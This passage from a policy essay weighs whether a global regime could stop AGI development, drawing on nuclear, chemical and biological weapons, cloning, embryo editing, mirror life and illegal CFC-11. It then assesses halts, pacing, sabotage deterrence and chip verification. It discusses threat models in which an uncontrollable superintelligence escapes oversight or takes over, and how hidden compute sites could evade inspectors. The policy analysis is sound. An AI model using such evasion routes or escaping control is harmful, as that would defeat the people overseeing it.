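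Inspectors could verify the destruction only of what governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had removed by June 2014. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. No country could give up chlorine, because water companies use it to treat water. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW had more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

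In his 2014 interview, Kemp hoped that nuclear weapons could acquire the stigma that chemical weapons already had. He said that the few dictators who built chemical weapons had become outcasts and eventually lost power, so few states wanted to copy them. After the interview, Assad used chemical weapons for at least four more years and stayed in power for ten. Most armies, though, had given theirs up without much regret, because troops can protect themselves with masks and suits, and a change of wind can carry the gas back to the side that released it.

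### Biological weapons and hands-on skill

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no firm proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch anyone.

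The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Premise 4 better than any other case. The Soviet Union hid a huge programme for more than a decade from rivals who were looking for it. From outside, a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, just as a data centre training a forbidden model looks like any other data centre. An accident and a defector eventually exposed the Soviet programme. A secret AI project with a large staff would run similar risks, but it could finish a frontier training run before anyone defected.

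Small groups have had much less success with biology. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread toxins and anthrax around Tokyo, but nobody died. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult also made sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The police had not stopped any of this work, and the biological attacks failed mainly because the cult's members weren't good enough at biology.

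Much of what they lacked was *tacit knowledge*, the hands-on skill that people learn by working beside someone who already has it and find hard to write down. Libya had the same problem with Khan's centrifuges. Kapoor and Narayanan cite tacit knowledge, along with materials and equipment, as a reason information from an AI model does not lead straight to a biological attack. AI may be weakening this barrier. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work. But a written test can't show whether a beginner with o3's help could do the work.

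The need for skill also limits who can build frontier AI, to some extent. Few engineers have kept tens of thousands of chips working together for months. But much of their knowledge is in code, which anyone can copy exactly, and a beginner can test an idea on a small model in an afternoon. Experienced staff also move between companies and take their knowledge with them. A group trying to build AGI would therefore probably find it easier than Aum did to obtain the skills it lacked, especially if AI systems could supply some of them.

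### Cloning, edited embryos and mirror life

The cases most like small-scale AI research come from biology laboratories that need neither rare materials nor large budgets. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on rules for resuming. Vermeer cites a participant's claim that every academic and industrial centre observed the pause. Five Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a secret programme to make weapons using genetic engineering. Vermeer sets biological weapons aside and classes genetic engineering as a technology without dual uses, which makes the control of genetic engineering look more successful than it was.

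Scottish scientists produced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious movement claimed one in 2002 but never provided evidence. Governments tried to negotiate a worldwide ban on human cloning but agreed only on a non-binding United Nations declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law against it. Grace points out that countries have held back from cloning people without explicitly coordinating. If Premises 3 and 4 were strictly true, somebody would have cloned a person by now. But cloning an animal usually takes many failed pregnancies, and a cloned child would be of little practical use to anyone.

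In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. According to Vermeer, other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. The public learned of it only when the news leaked and He confirmed it. The work broke Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only a year after the twins were born.

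Scientists then disagreed about whether a worldwide moratorium was necessary. The World Health Organization and the American national academies both proposed conditions for any future trial but did not recommend a moratorium outright. By the end of 2025 the three children from He Jiankui's experiment were still the only confirmed gene-edited children, but investors had begun to fund work on embryo editing. Preventive, an American start-up, had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to study whether the procedure could be made safe, and at least two other companies had similar aims. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium.

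Biologists are also trying to forbid something that nobody can yet make. The molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would be made of the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror life, argued in *Science* that nobody should create it unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They thought it was at least a decade away. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which earlier steps to restrict and which to allow, since individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs.

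Like AGI, mirror life does not exist yet, and some of the people best placed to build it have warned against it. But those biologists have stopped working towards it and lose little by stopping, while AI researchers who sign warnings often work for companies that are still competing to build AGI.

### Illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas once widely used in refrigerators and insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, even developing countries had to stop making it by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although no government reported any production.

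Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The gas escapes from the foam, so it could be detected even when the factories were hidden. The government raided factories, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The illegal producers had probably been operating for around six years.

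### How AI compares

| Case | Scarce input | Visibility | Motive | What got through | How long control held | AI by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Low for centrifuges, high for tests | Strong in a few states | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea; South Africa for a time | Since 1970, imperfectly | Frontier chips are also scarce, but the number needed keeps falling |
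| Chemical weapons | None | Low until use | Weak for most armies | Syria | Since 1997, with breaches | Altering an open-weight model is similarly cheap and hard to see |
| Biological weapons | Hands-on skill | Very low | Strong in the Soviet Union | The Soviet programme | Never held there | Skill spreads more easily as code |
| Human cloning | Specialists and egg donors | Low until a birth | Weak | Nothing confirmed | Since 1996 | Demand is far stronger |
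| Edited embryos | Specialists and a clinic | Low until a birth | Growing | Three children | Until 2018, then again to at least 2025 | Investors arrived much earlier |
| Mirror life | Methods nobody has yet | Untested | Weak | Nothing known | Since 2024 | Companies are openly trying to build AGI |
| CFC-11 | None | High, from air samples | Modest savings | Foam makers, about 2012 to 2018 | Restored about a year after exposure | Training leaves no chemical trace |

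Barnett and colleagues' objection about weak demand applies to much of this table. One way to allow for it is to look only at those who clearly tried hard. Among states, the Soviet Union, Syria, Pakistan and North Korea got the weapons they wanted. Libya gave up, Iraq lost its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iran is not known to have obtained a bomb after almost four decades. Among smaller groups, Aum failed with biological weapons but killed people with sarin, He Jiankui succeeded with a small team, and the foam makers carried on for years.

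These cases are too few to give a success rate, and they exclude any programme that was never discovered. They suggest that Premise 4 is roughly right about capable states and about activities cheap enough for a small laboratory or factory. The premise is much weaker for small groups attempting something expensive, because such groups usually failed for lack of skill or equipment, whether or not anyone was watching. Training a frontier model is still expensive in this sense, but a small group can afford to alter a released one.

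The commercial incentive to break the rules is stronger for AI than for most of these technologies. The foam makers are the only group in the table that broke the rules mainly for commercial gain, and legal substitutes would have cost them only a little more. Narrower AI systems could be a legal substitute for AGI, but a company that expected AGI to do most human work would give up far more by settling for them than a foam maker does by switching.

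### Where the comparisons fail

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because it can be copied for free. Khan's network had to buy or make around a million parts to equip Libya, which still couldn't use them. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AGI would need only chips and ordinary engineering to run it. A single leaked file could also supply everyone, whereas North Korea's bombs don't help other countries get their own. Controls on AGI would therefore have to take effect mostly before it was built.

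Frontier training is easier to control than uranium enrichment has become. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with modest resources, but only one company sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. A small centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary building and uses little electricity, while 30,000 H100s would draw about 40 megawatts. If Kemp is right, Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of uranium with AI leads them to overestimate how hard it is to get enriched uranium and, at least for now, to underestimate how hard it is to get the chips.

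The greatest difference between nuclear technology and AI may be how fast the requirements change. The equipment needed for enrichment stayed much the same for half a century, and states took about twenty years to catch up with it. By then the NPT was in force, and most countries had decided they were better off without a bomb. At the historical rate, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls a hundredfold in less than four and a half years. Chip controls could still give governments time to change what people want, but far less time than the early nuclear controls gave them.

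Vermeer thinks parts of the nuclear control system could work for dangerous AI if it needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. If it becomes possible on ordinary computers, he suggests relying more on shared norms among researchers, as genetic engineers have done, and warns that aggressive controls could do more harm than good. Norms look weak for controlling AGI. They have held best against cloning and mirror life, which almost nobody wants, and He Jiankui needed only a small team to break the norm against editing embryos.

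Vermeer also argues that a moratorium is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the danger. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and the developers, including some who had signed, ignored it. He allows that an incident that frightened the public might change this. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, but it killed nobody, whereas nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities by the time governments negotiated the NPT.

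## Whether a regime has to stop everyone

None of the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons stopped everyone, but few people conclude from North Korea's bomb that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was worthless. Under Premise 5, the standard for AGI is stricter, and a regime achieves nothing unless it stops everyone. Whether that standard is reasonable depends on which danger governments want the regime to prevent.

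### Misuse, races and loss of control

*Misuse* means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to attack a power grid or make a virus. Each additional person with access adds some risk, so controls that stop only some people are still useful. Suppose 1,000 groups want to carry out an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in any year once it has a capable model. If all of them have one, we should expect about one successful attack a year. If controls keep the model from 900 of them, we should expect about one a decade. The real benefit would be smaller, because the groups that get round the controls would probably be the most skilled, like the launderers who went on using Tornado Cash. A leak of the model's weights would also undo most of the benefit at once, since all 1,000 groups could copy the file.

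A race is dangerous because developers who fear that a rival will overtake them spend less time on safety. The leaders' speed matters most, and an agreement among them would ease the pressure to rush even if a group several years behind ignored it. Leaks would make the race much worse only if they brought someone close enough to threaten the leaders. A few hundred smuggled chips would not do that, but the hundreds of thousands that reached China might.

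A regime can tolerate the fewest escapes when the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control. If one such system could kill everyone, a single project that escaped the regime might be enough to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and conclude that a halt must extend to all countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for such a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

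Even on these figures, a regime that doesn't stop everyone would still delay decentralised AGI for some time. Governments should ask whether that delay is long enough, rather than whether the regime stops everyone. To guard against misuse, they need enough time to build defences. If the threat is an uncontrollable superintelligence, the regime has to stop everyone who could build one until researchers learn how to make one safe.

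Some leaks are also much harder for governments to reverse than others, and Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay) sorts them on that basis in *The Closing Window* (2026). A state that refuses to admit inspectors can later let them in. Finding chips that have already spread widely would be difficult, and taking back a better training method would be almost impossible. So would getting rid of a dangerous model, even one its developer never released. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and no developer could prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all.

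Peter Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could automate much of AI research, even if it could do little harm itself. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. He wants governments to act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may not notice when they have lost control.

### How much delay is worth having

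During any delay, people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. Carlsmith has estimated how quickly safety must improve to justify another year of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay exposes the average person to an extra 0.75% chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

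Carlsmith assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, which strengthens the case against waiting. Even so, waiting another year is worth it for someone who cares mostly about whether humanity survives if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mostly about people alive today, the cut would have to be about 1 percentage point.

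Suppose the risk is 20% when a pause begins, and a year of research brings it down to 17%. That year was worth it both to someone concerned mostly with living people and to someone concerned mostly with the survival of humanity. If by the tenth year research removes only 0.3 points a year, the first person would want to end the pause, while the second would still wait. Carlsmith thinks the required yearly reduction is quite easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. But his calculation describes an ideal pause that covers everyone, starts and stops at the right times, and has no side effects. A real pause would have to reduce the risk by more, to make up for any harm it did.

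In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favours a shorter delay because he counts only the interests of people already alive. He assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. If the choice were between launching now and never, a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still increase their life expectancy, because 4% of 1,400 years is 56, which is more than 40. When he allows safety to improve with time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years and often zero. Carlsmith objects that Bostrom's figures overstate the yearly risk of death, and that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission.

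Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it, because researchers can learn most from the system itself. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), also argued that a pause would hold back safety research, by limiting it to models no stronger than GPT-4. In her view, researchers achieved little in the years before 2020, when they had no general-purpose models to study. A pause that began now would leave them far stronger models. But waiting until AGI exists, as Bostrom suggests, would create the kind of model that Peter Barnett thinks governments could never be sure of containing.

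Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last several decades, partly because of algorithmic progress and partly because a government might withdraw after a change of leader. But he thinks a pause of a few years is achievable, and he expects the first years to be the most useful for safety research. If he is right, a regime that failed after five years could still have provided most of its benefit.

It is less clear that a few years would be enough. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that nobody could say when the breakthroughs that safety requires would come, and that even decades might not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use a pause to make some people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. He would rather have AI systems do much of the safety research, which could be faster, but a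 regime would then have to let capable models run on large numbers of chips. If safety takes decades, Premise 5 is close to the truth for superintelligence, because a regime that lasted only a few years would probably just postpone the disaster.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Misuse allows a less demanding strategy than stopping everyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes that governments use *adaptation buffers* to build defences. An adaptation buffer is the period between when people can see that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and when that capability is widely available.

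Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. The most advanced models cost more to train every year, so governments can concentrate on the largest data centres. But once a model can help a novice to make smallpox, that ability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

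Governments can lengthen a buffer by starting it sooner or delaying its end. Researchers can predict a capability sooner, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon, and developers can delay the spread by keeping a new model private for a while. Toner's suggestions for using the time include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends more attention to adaptation, because controlling which systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it blocks useful applications too.

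Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence. Open models were roughly half a year behind the frontier in cybersecurity in 2026. A browser company can fix a flaw and update most users in that time, but a hospital may keep vulnerable equipment for many years. A halt at the frontier would help, because defenders would not face a new capability while still dealing with the last one. Slower releases of open models would also help.

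Toner admits that buffers might be too short if AI advances very quickly, especially if several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to an AI takeover, because they have long experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines more capable than people.

### Would a leaky regime make things worse?

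Narayanan and Kapoor think relying on non-proliferation would be both ineffective and harmful. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that malicious actors can ignore licences. In their 2026 essay for the same institute, they add that non-proliferation can gain a few months at most, since public models are only that far behind. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

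But the gap is that short partly because American and Chinese companies are free to publish their models, and a regime that bound both countries could widen it.

They also object that non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint. A leak of weights or a cheaper way to train could suddenly remove the protection, and the damage "when the dam eventually breaks" would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. They prefer to spread defences widely, for example by paying people who report security flaws and by giving schools and hospitals AI tools for finding them. They note that automated tools anyone can download have for years found flaws far faster than people do, and that defenders have used these tools well, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

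This is a good reason to invest in resilience, but a government can do that and restrict AI development. The two conflict only if controls take money or attention away from other defences. That could happen, though Narayanan and Kapoor themselves blame America's neglect of resilience mainly on a government that struggles to pass laws and coordinate its agencies, and those problems existed without strict controls on AI. Even an imperfect regime could also give hospitals and power companies time they need to improve their defences.

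Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones. A single flaw could then expose all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study the models' safety. These problems would be serious under a regime that licensed a few favoured companies, but less so under one that held every developer to the same limit and left existing models in wide use.

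They concede that non-proliferation might be necessary if AI became superintelligent, but they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Their dispute with Scher and colleagues is therefore largely about which danger is real. If the main danger is misuse, resilience can provide much of the protection needed, but it offers far less against a system that could outwit everyone.

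A pause could also end with a sudden jump in capabilities, before anyone could test the new systems properly. Belrose points out that if governments halt AI development but not chip development, computing will keep getting cheaper. If the same money buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, it will buy 16 times as much after ten years. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production or lifting the pause gradually, though Belrose doubts that politicians would manage an orderly end. The problem is much smaller for a short pause, since the same money would buy only 2.3 times as much after three years.

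### Careful and careless developers

Belrose's other main worry is who would continue developing AI during a pause. She expected only some Western countries to take part. The least cautious researchers would then work for laboratories in other countries, possibly without leaving home, and illegal projects would rent foreign chips to avoid detection. Governments outside the pause would encourage AI investment, hoping to take the lead.

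Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its AGI, and a careless one, a year behind, has a 30% chance. If the careful developer spends six months on safety and cuts its risk to 8%, the world is safer. If it waits eighteen months, the careless developer builds AGI first and the risk rises to 30%. A pause that doesn't stop everyone can therefore be worse than no pause, which is a stronger objection than Premise 5.

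The objection applies once the pause lasts longer than its members' lead over everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States alone has a lead of about six months. The United States and China together have a lead of a couple of years, which they could extend by keeping chips from outsiders. Carlsmith suggests a regime should also adjust its safety standards if unapproved projects are catching up. In the example, the careful developer would go ahead after eleven months even if it had hoped for eighteen.

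Including China in the regime answers only part of the objection. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian countries. A pause gives lagging countries time to catch up, and joint safety reviews could reveal the leading countries' methods. Governments would have to weigh any loss of ground against the time they gained.

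### Whether lasting control needs a police state

Belrose doubts that the world could enforce a pause. She also argues that the global government needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument about pauses of more than a few decades, though he admits that it is uncertain. He argues that if chips and methods keep improving, training AGI will eventually become cheap. To prevent it everywhere, governments would then have to monitor ordinary computing, suppress the publication of ideas, and force unwilling countries to comply.

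The reply is that governments have halted progress in individual fields without controlling the rest of society. American regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. Strict rules had helped make reactors too expensive to build, and most people's lives went on as before. Stopping human cloning has not required a police state either.

Such restrictions work largely by taking away money and careers. Most researchers need salaries, equipment and colleagues, and most investors want a product they can legally sell. If a ban removes these, many people will move to other work, and the few who continue illegally will make slower progress. Preventing an invention is also easier than stopping its spread, because before it exists nobody has a working example to copy and investors can't be sure it will make money.

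This reply is convincing as long as AGI requires thousands of chips and a large staff. Nuclear power stations never became cheap enough for a hobbyist to build, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. AI researchers can also work remotely, and a finished system is easy to copy. The fear of a police state is therefore a strong objection to a permanent ban, but a much weaker one to a pause of a few years.

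Even a short pause could concentrate power. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could approve rival states' AI without owning any itself, as an aviation regulator does with aircraft. He worries most about a plan in which one country or coalition uses military superiority, perhaps based on AI, to impose restraint on everyone else. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and making their powers expire on a fixed date.

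### Restricting research

The threat to liberty would be much greater if governments restricted research as well as chips. An inspector enforcing a limit on chips can count machines in known buildings and ignore everyone who doesn't own many. But improving a training method may take only a good idea and a few small experiments. An authority would need to know what researchers were reading, writing and telling one another to be sure that nobody was doing this. Carlsmith calls the surveillance this would require "much scarier" than anything needed for chips.

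Peter Barnett nevertheless thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A limit on training compute set at a hundredth of what a dangerous model requires would last about thirteen months at the highest rate and just over four years at the lowest. Carlsmith's hope of a few years fits the lower rate better.

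Peter Barnett suggests checking compliance by keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a state that kept inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them away from its classified research too.

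Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about a ban on research within one country, since governments already forbid work on biological weapons. He is much less optimistic about a ban between rival countries. The United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres, but it could hardly rule out a secret team working on better methods with a small number of chips. Each government might then continue its own research because it expected the other to. Their progress would reduce how long any limit on chips stayed effective, and governments that foresaw this might leave an agreement early or never sign it.

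Limits on chips would also slow research somewhat, so governments that wanted a pause of a few years might rely on those limits and leave most research alone. A pause of several decades would probably require them to police research too. Even tracking every leading researcher would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to check what those systems were doing, including any that ran on just a few chips.

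## Which global regimes could work if some development escapes

No regime is likely to find every secret team with a few chips, so governments need to know how much hidden development each kind of regime can survive. Proposals range from a permanent ban on AGI to no limits on development.

### A permanent ban

The closest thing to a detailed plan for permanently banning AGI and superintelligence is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which would have developers build other kinds of AI instead. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI hardware would report its computation to the agency, which would agree on limits with its members. Countries that refused to join would have trouble buying high-end chips.

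A permanent regime is so hard to maintain because methods keep improving, and Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit as they do. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve 3-fold a year, so the smallest group of chips that inspectors need to watch shrinks at the same rate. A rule that began with groups of 16 H100s would have to cover a single H100 after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

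A permanent ban would therefore need nearly every country to take part, and even a little hidden research might end it by producing a much cheaper method of building AGI. Supporters could reply that members might renew the ban every few years for as long as they could enforce it, but in practice that would be a series of temporary halts.

### A temporary halt by treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for a halt that would last until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades. It sets these limits:

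| Activity | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Pluralis-8B used 3 × 10²² |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it | Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | About a week's work for 400 H100s |
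| Linking chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only at registered, monitored sites | Each participant in Covenant-72B had the equivalent of at least 18 |

People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members would have 120 days to register their chips and move them to monitored sites. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council where each had a veto. Most other countries would also have to join, and Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring them in.

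The halt could survive small illegal projects. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A large hidden site is a much more serious problem. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100s, but a site just below that size could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times the limit. The draft treaty relies on each country's own authorities to find smaller sites, with foreign inspectors overseeing the search. That should work against companies and criminals, but much less well against a government that is hiding the site itself.

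Many American officials would object most to losing their country's lead, which Scher and colleagues admit the treaty would give up. The National Institute for Public Policy, a national-security think tank, argues that China is behind in important areas and so gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. It also argues that treaties which count and cap weapons do not suit a general-purpose technology like AI. But the treaty would count chips, and the institute itself describes the contest over AI as a competition for industrial inputs. The first objection is harder to answer. A lead is worthless if it ends in a superintelligence that nobody can control, but that argument will persuade only people who take the danger seriously to give up a lead.

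Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

### Verified pacing of frontier developers

Amodei wants frontier companies to keep developing AI, but more slowly. His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a general duty to pace frontier development. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, an arrangement Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

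The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Amodei suggests the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic has so far imposed only 14 days on itself. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Anthropic has also postponed pre-training of its next models from November to January and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

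If a company produces a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen that interval to nine months at most, and probably less, because staff could meanwhile keep working with older models.

This would be much easier to start than a treaty, because only American companies would have to take part at first. Volunteer networks and small groups would hardly affect it, because the aim is for safety work to keep up with the leading models. Chinese companies would matter a great deal, because if the nearest one is six months behind, two full 90-day delays would use up the American lead. Amodei would protect that lead with export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

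Pacing would last longer if China did it too. The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

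Critics doubt that pacing would slow anyone enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and says Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risk very small. Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf, because it asks for a law that would bind Anthropic too. The law would also leave states free to pass stricter ones and would not protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz's objection still stands, because if careful companies can't control a superintelligence, pacing only postpones the loss of control.

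### Non-proliferation led by a few powers

Under this design, a few countries continue to develop frontier AI and try to stop everyone else from doing so. Belfield (2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) proposes domestic regulation, an inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty, and a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

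The United States and the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines would have to take part. Other countries would presumably accept a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, giving up frontier development in return for access to the results. The leaders would keep advancing, so a hidden project years behind would be unlikely to overtake them. It might still reach AGI eventually, because the number of chips needed would fall each year.

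China is the main difficulty for this scheme. It has its own chips and strong models, and if agreements with adversaries come last, it has plenty of time to race before anyone offers it a deal. It might also see the scheme as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

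One reply is to share the benefits with China from the beginning. An essay in Lawfare argues that a race is too dangerous and disarmament would sacrifice too much, and proposes a joint laboratory. Models can be copied for free, so America could share its best ones with China and still use them. But it would lose its advantage over China, and that advantage is the main reason many American officials want to lead. Non-proliferation also does little to slow the leaders, so it offers no protection if they lose control of their AI.

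### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and escalate to bombing the data centre. Each state would know this, so none would make the attempt.

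Nobody has to join a regime that deters AGI projects by threatening sabotage, but at least two states need good intelligence and the ability to attack. A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so deterrence works only against large, visible projects. A volunteer network would be a poor target even if everyone knew about it, because its machines might be in dozens of countries, including the attacker's own.

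The greatest danger is a war between nuclear powers. Governments have no agreed test for when an AI project has become threatening enough to attack, so one might act on a mistaken guess. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that rivals might attack the United States because they believe its AI will give it decisive power, even if that is technically impossible. They suggest that the United States could lower this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals.

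Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose reducing the danger by having states spell out in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres away from cities. The threat of sabotage could be most useful as a reason to negotiate, because a government that fears it has more to gain from letting inspectors show its rivals that it is not building anything dangerous.

### Resilience without limits on development

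The last possibility is to let AI spread and prepare society for it, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Each country could do this alone, for its own benefit. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for an American government resilience plan that involves every department, although it also calls for more government testing of frontier models.

A regime that relies on resilience can work with any number of hidden projects, as long as defenders can cope with what those projects build. Scher and colleagues doubt that they always could. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have better tools for a while. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic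 and too hard to defend against.

That is a guess about technologies that nobody has invented, so it can't settle the argument. Governments that choose any of the other designs would need resilience too, because capable open-weight models are already public.

### Verification as a package

A halt, or pacing that includes China, depends on governments being able to check on each other. No single method is enough, so most proposals combine four:

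1. Each government declares its data centres, its chips and its larger training runs.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and check what they are doing.
3. Intelligence services look for undeclared sites, using satellites, electricity records and intercepted messages.
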